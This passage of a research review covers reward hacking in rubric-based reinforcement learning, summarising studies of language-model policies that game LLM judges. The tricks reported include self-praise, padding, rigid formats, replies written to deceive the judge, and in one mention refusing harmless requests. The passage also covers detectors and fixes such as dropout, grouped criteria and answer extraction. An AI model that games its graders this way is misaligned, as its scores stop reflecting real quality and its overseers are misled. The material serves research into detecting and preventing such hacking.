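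The instructions to these judges are a more serious concern. "Rubric-free" means only that the judges didn't receive the rubric written for the question. Their prompt listed conciseness and relevance among the five qualities, and included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. The judges therefore had a description of the trained policy's main faults before they read its answers.

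Such wording can greatly change the result. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare another of their trained models with the untrained one on medical questions. It preferred the trained model on 20.7% of questions with Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and on 88.6% with another published prompt. They didn't repeat the test for the policy trained on the standard rubric reward, so we don't know how much of the reversal would remain under a different prompt. There is good evidence that this policy's answers are longer and contain more false claims. Whether that outweighs their more complete coverage depends on how much a reader values each. A preference also isn't a safety test, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues for clinical answers.

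Results from other kinds of tasks are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained models without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained model in dialogue and creative writing. In creative writing, they chose the untrained model in less than 2% of pairs. In science, one judge chose it in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

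Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and only on medical and science questions. They didn't study personas, system-prompt rules or safety over many turns. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give partial credit could easily affect a two-part criterion such as "stays in character and uses the visitor's name". The imbalance between presence and absence criteria may not carry over, because safety rubrics contain many prohibitions. Under such a rubric, a policy might raise its score by leaving things out, as OpenAI's comparison model did when it learned to refuse harmless requests.

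## Attempts to prevent rubric hacking

RIFL adds two criteria to every rubric to counter self-praise, but developers can write such criteria only after noticing the trick. Other remedies try to reduce the reward for whole families of tricks. These are hard to test because in an ordinary training run nobody knows exactly which weakness the policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began.

### Planting a bias in the judge

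Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this problem by planting the weakness themselves. Their training setup, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the reply against the rubric as usual. The other looks only for a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase. The reward is

r = r_clean + α·b

where r_clean is the ordinary rubric score, b is 1 if the reply contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The software records both parts, so the researchers can tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

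Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts and on health questions from HealthBench. Each run had one planted bias, which gave a bonus for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. They counted hacking as starting at the step when about a fifth of all replies earned the bonus and the rewarded feature was also common among the highest-scoring replies. By this definition, hacking can begin before the clean score falls.

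| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | not given | none |
| Three-part format | Health | not given | none |

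The odds ratio compares how often good and bad replies contained the feature during the first 60 steps. If 10% of the bad replies contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of the good ones did. Training toward good replies therefore discourages self-praise at first, which may explain why the policy took so long to start using it. The pattern is based on six runs and isn't exact, since certain words had the highest ratio on instructions but only the third-earliest onset. RIFL's policy, trained with a different judge, started using self-praise early in training.

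Once the policy had found a bias, its ability to produce the rewarded feature limited how fast it could exploit that bias. On health questions, the share of high-scoring replies with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and doubling the bonus didn't speed this up. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature before training, it produced the words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

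The bias toward self-praise was the hardest to find and did the most damage. The model trained with a self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. In a small human check, two of the researchers regraded replies from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

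### Finding the onset in a training log

Because the onset of hacking is known in CHERRL, it can also be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, that receives the prompts, rubrics, replies and total rewards from a finished run, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late replies, guesses what has changed, uses short programs to count the suspected feature, and then looks more closely at the steps around where the feature starts to spread. They compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a monitor that checks 16 fixed steps without tools.

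| Detector | Total error over six runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 steps | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 steps | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | missed three runs | $0.003 |

Most of RHDA's error comes from the format run, where it was off by 82 steps. The shortcut spread so gradually in that run that any onset between steps 301 and 443 was defensible. In the other five runs, RHDA was off by about eight steps on average.

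The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than at explaining it. In the run that rewarded blessing phrases, it reported that the policy was padding its replies with commentary about the reply itself, so a developer who acted on the report might have fixed the wrong thing. Because the policy exploited the planted bias in all six test runs, the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm about a healthy policy. The agent also worked from complete logs, which is easier than giving a warning during training.

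### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

Wang and colleagues leave fixes to future work. *Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, proposes a fix for a weakness caused by keeping the rubric the same throughout training. Many rubrics contain general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can earn that credit repeatedly by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

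At each training step, the software leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three:

r = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + m_k w_k c_k) / (m₁w₁ + … + m_k w_k)

Here m is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't, while w and c are the weights and verdicts as before. All rollouts for a prompt use the same selected criteria, since GRPO would otherwise compare rollouts graded on different criteria. The judge still grades against the full rubric in a single call, so the method adds no judge calls.

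Suppose two replies each lead their group by four points, one from a single four-point criterion and the other from four one-point criteria. If dropout independently keeps each criterion half the time, both leads average two points. But the first lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. So dropout makes the reward least dependable for a reply that relies on one criterion. The Scale AI team offers this as an intuition and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism. Dropout also does little against vague replies if the judge gives credit for vague mentions on every criterion, because such replies do well whichever criteria remain.

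The team trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' replies to questions from other benchmarks. During ordinary training, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it climbed to 72%.

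These are averages for steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

| Policy and subject | Stronger judge: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Gap: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
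| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Dropout helped much more in science than in medicine, and even in science most of the gap remained. The team tried dropping 60% of the criteria only on the 8B model in medicine, where it lowered the stronger judge's score to 27.7, below the score from ordinary training.

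Nearly all these results come from single runs. Only the 4B model in medicine with 50% dropped was run twice, scoring 26.2 and 23.1. The ordinary run scored 23.2, so the three-point gain in the table disappears if the 23.1 run is used instead.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because the policy can still earn the reward from whichever copy remains. With three copies and 50% dropout, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises this to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4B model in medicine and compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

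Stopping training early may be a simpler alternative to dropout. At their best checkpoints, the 8B science models scored 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout mainly limits the damage from training for too long. A model trained without dropout and stopped at its peak would be much better than one trained with dropout for 600 steps. Finding that peak requires either a stronger judge or a warning signal such as the self-internalization gap.

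The stronger judge graded the replies using the benchmarks' own criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but no people graded the replies. Scores on the training rubrics would not have helped this comparison, because GPT-4o-mini gave all three 8B medical runs between 97.6% and 98.0%.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which keeps a rubric's criteria but combines them differently, so that easy points cannot make up for a crucial failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, and rewrites each group as a paragraph. A reply earns a dimension's combined weight only if it meets every requirement in that dimension. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the reply fail the dimension regardless of what else it contains.

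Suppose a dimension has three criteria worth one point each, and the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. If the reward is the sum of the points, the expected reward rises by 0.1 points. Under ProRubric, it rises by 3 × 0.1 × p, where p is the probability that the reply meets the other two criteria. If the policy meets each of those independently 30% of the time, the gain is 0.027 points, and at 90% it is 0.243. ProRubric therefore gives much less reward for isolated easy points and more for completing a dimension.

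One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | giving only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | leaving out CT scans of both regions |
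| Clear communication | 20 | using unexplained jargon |

The reward is still a sum across dimensions, so a reply that called the situation non-urgent but passed the other three dimensions would earn 174/233, or 0.75. Discussing possible causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency, because the group for causes received more of the original weight. The judge also returns a single verdict for each paragraph, so the software can't confirm that the judge checked every requirement.

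Given the shorter prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained with a weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician-written criteria, one of which requires that emergency advice not be buried in too much text. The ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both. Its reply here was less than half as long, but on average its replies were only about 16% shorter.

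Most of the policies below had three training runs with a rubric reward, each from a different random seed. Appropriateness scores again use the held-out physicians' criteria, and coverage scores use HealthBench's criteria for each conversation.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
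| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| ProRubric, with a penalty for drifting | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and required no rewriting. The evidence for ProRubric is stronger in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness relative to the weighted sum, while methods that changed only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2.

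The added criterion requires the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It resembles RIFL's remedy and helped under every aggregation rule. But it is close to what the appropriateness test measures, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. The training judge also applied it poorly. In a sample of the judge's rejections of the untrained model's answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified about half as unwarranted.

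The table shows that with a moderate penalty for drifting from the original model, ProRubric kept nearly half its gain in coverage and recovered about two-thirds of the appropriateness it had lost. The researchers argue that such penalties restore appropriateness only by stopping learning, but that describes the strongest penalty they tried, not the moderate one.

ProRubric scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, with 61.1 versus 62.9 for the 4B model and 64.9 versus 65.8 for the 8B model. ResearchQA rewards complete surveys of a subject, so a method that discourages long lists can lower scores there. With the 4B model, ProRubric also scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond (43.9 versus 44.7), though which method scored higher varied between training runs.

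More seriously, ProRubric's appropriateness scores remained far below the untrained model's at both sizes. Training the 4B model to imitate high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning, raised its appropriateness score to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. But imitation lowered the 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by about seven.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the dimensions and graded these tests. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench's criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, and dimensions written by another model gave a similar result. The choice of judge mattered more without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers over ProRubric's in 33% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 80%.

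### Extracting an answer before checking it

A judge can give credit for something the reply never says, and regrouping the criteria doesn't prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in tasks about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, the judge only extracts the value from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct one.

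Suppose a question asks for the time on a station clock in a picture. The judge receives the question, the reply and an instruction to find the stated time, but not the picture or the correct answer, 18:15. If the reply discusses the clock's hands without giving a time, the judge should return nothing, and the grading program gives no credit. A judge that could see the picture might work out the time itself and fill it in.

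A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data. For the rest, the judge compares the reply with a written reference and scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A reply gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Meeting additional criteria therefore can't make up for failing an essential one, which makes this rule stricter than ProRubric's.

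Yu and colleagues trained the judge on about 18,000 examples, using the median verdicts of several stronger models as labels. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. They then had language models write 1,000 faulty replies and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit:

| Faulty reply | Full method | Correct values visible | Image visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
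| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% |

On ordinary replies, all four versions were about 95% accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit of hiding the answers. The full method still gave deceptive replies undeserved credit on 18% of criteria. The rate was higher for criteria with a program (21.4%) than for those the judge graded itself (13.7%). A program can compare two values correctly but still give undeserved credit if one of the values it receives wasn't in the reply.

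A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these rewards averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data. It averaged 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer, and 73.5 before training. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the improvement is less likely to reflect only a judge's preference. However, for both methods, Yu and colleagues picked the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks. They also didn't train a policy on the same rubrics with an ordinary judge, so the policy results support detailed rubrics but don't show that extraction reduces hacking. The evidence for that comes only from the artificial replies.

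The method suits criteria such as a word limit or a starting dose, but it helps little with ones such as a calm tone or well-timed sympathy.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Even a perfectly accurate judge can't enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for such gaps during training. After each step, GPT-OSS-120B writes a report on every rollout, noting signs of reward hacking and rubric flaws that may have encouraged it. GPT-5.1 summarizes the reports and retrieves related records from earlier in training. It can then add, reword, delete, split, merge or reweight criteria, or leave the rubric unchanged.

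The records are meant to prevent the system from repeating mistakes. Suppose a new criterion for completeness makes replies longer, and a later revision removes it. Without a record of this, the system might add the criterion again 50 steps later. Developers can keep one rubric for all prompts or revise a separate rubric for each.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for up to 400 steps. To find out what the revisions contributed, they compared four ways of using a single shared rubric:

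| Rubric during training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version throughout | 38.9 | 33.7 | 80.6 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 80.7 |
| Final version throughout | 40.9 | 35.5 | 81.3 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 81.6 |

Revising without the memory hardly helped, while adding it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by about two points. The gains on GPQA-Diamond and IFEval don't depend on a judge's preferences, but these benchmarks measure ability, and a model can improve on them while still exploiting its training judge elsewhere. The reports may also include correct answers, which would give the revision system information that the policy doesn't have.

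The revision system processes about 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. Wu and colleagues found that it added about 5% to the training time because it runs alongside training. Pausing training to wait for each revision added 92% and produced nearly the same scores.

Training with the final version of the rubric from the start worked almost as well as revising the rubric during training. The 0.3-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of one AMARIS model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a better rubric rather than from changing it during training. A developer could make the revisions once and reuse the final rubric, although Wu and colleagues caution that another model may fail in different ways and need different criteria.
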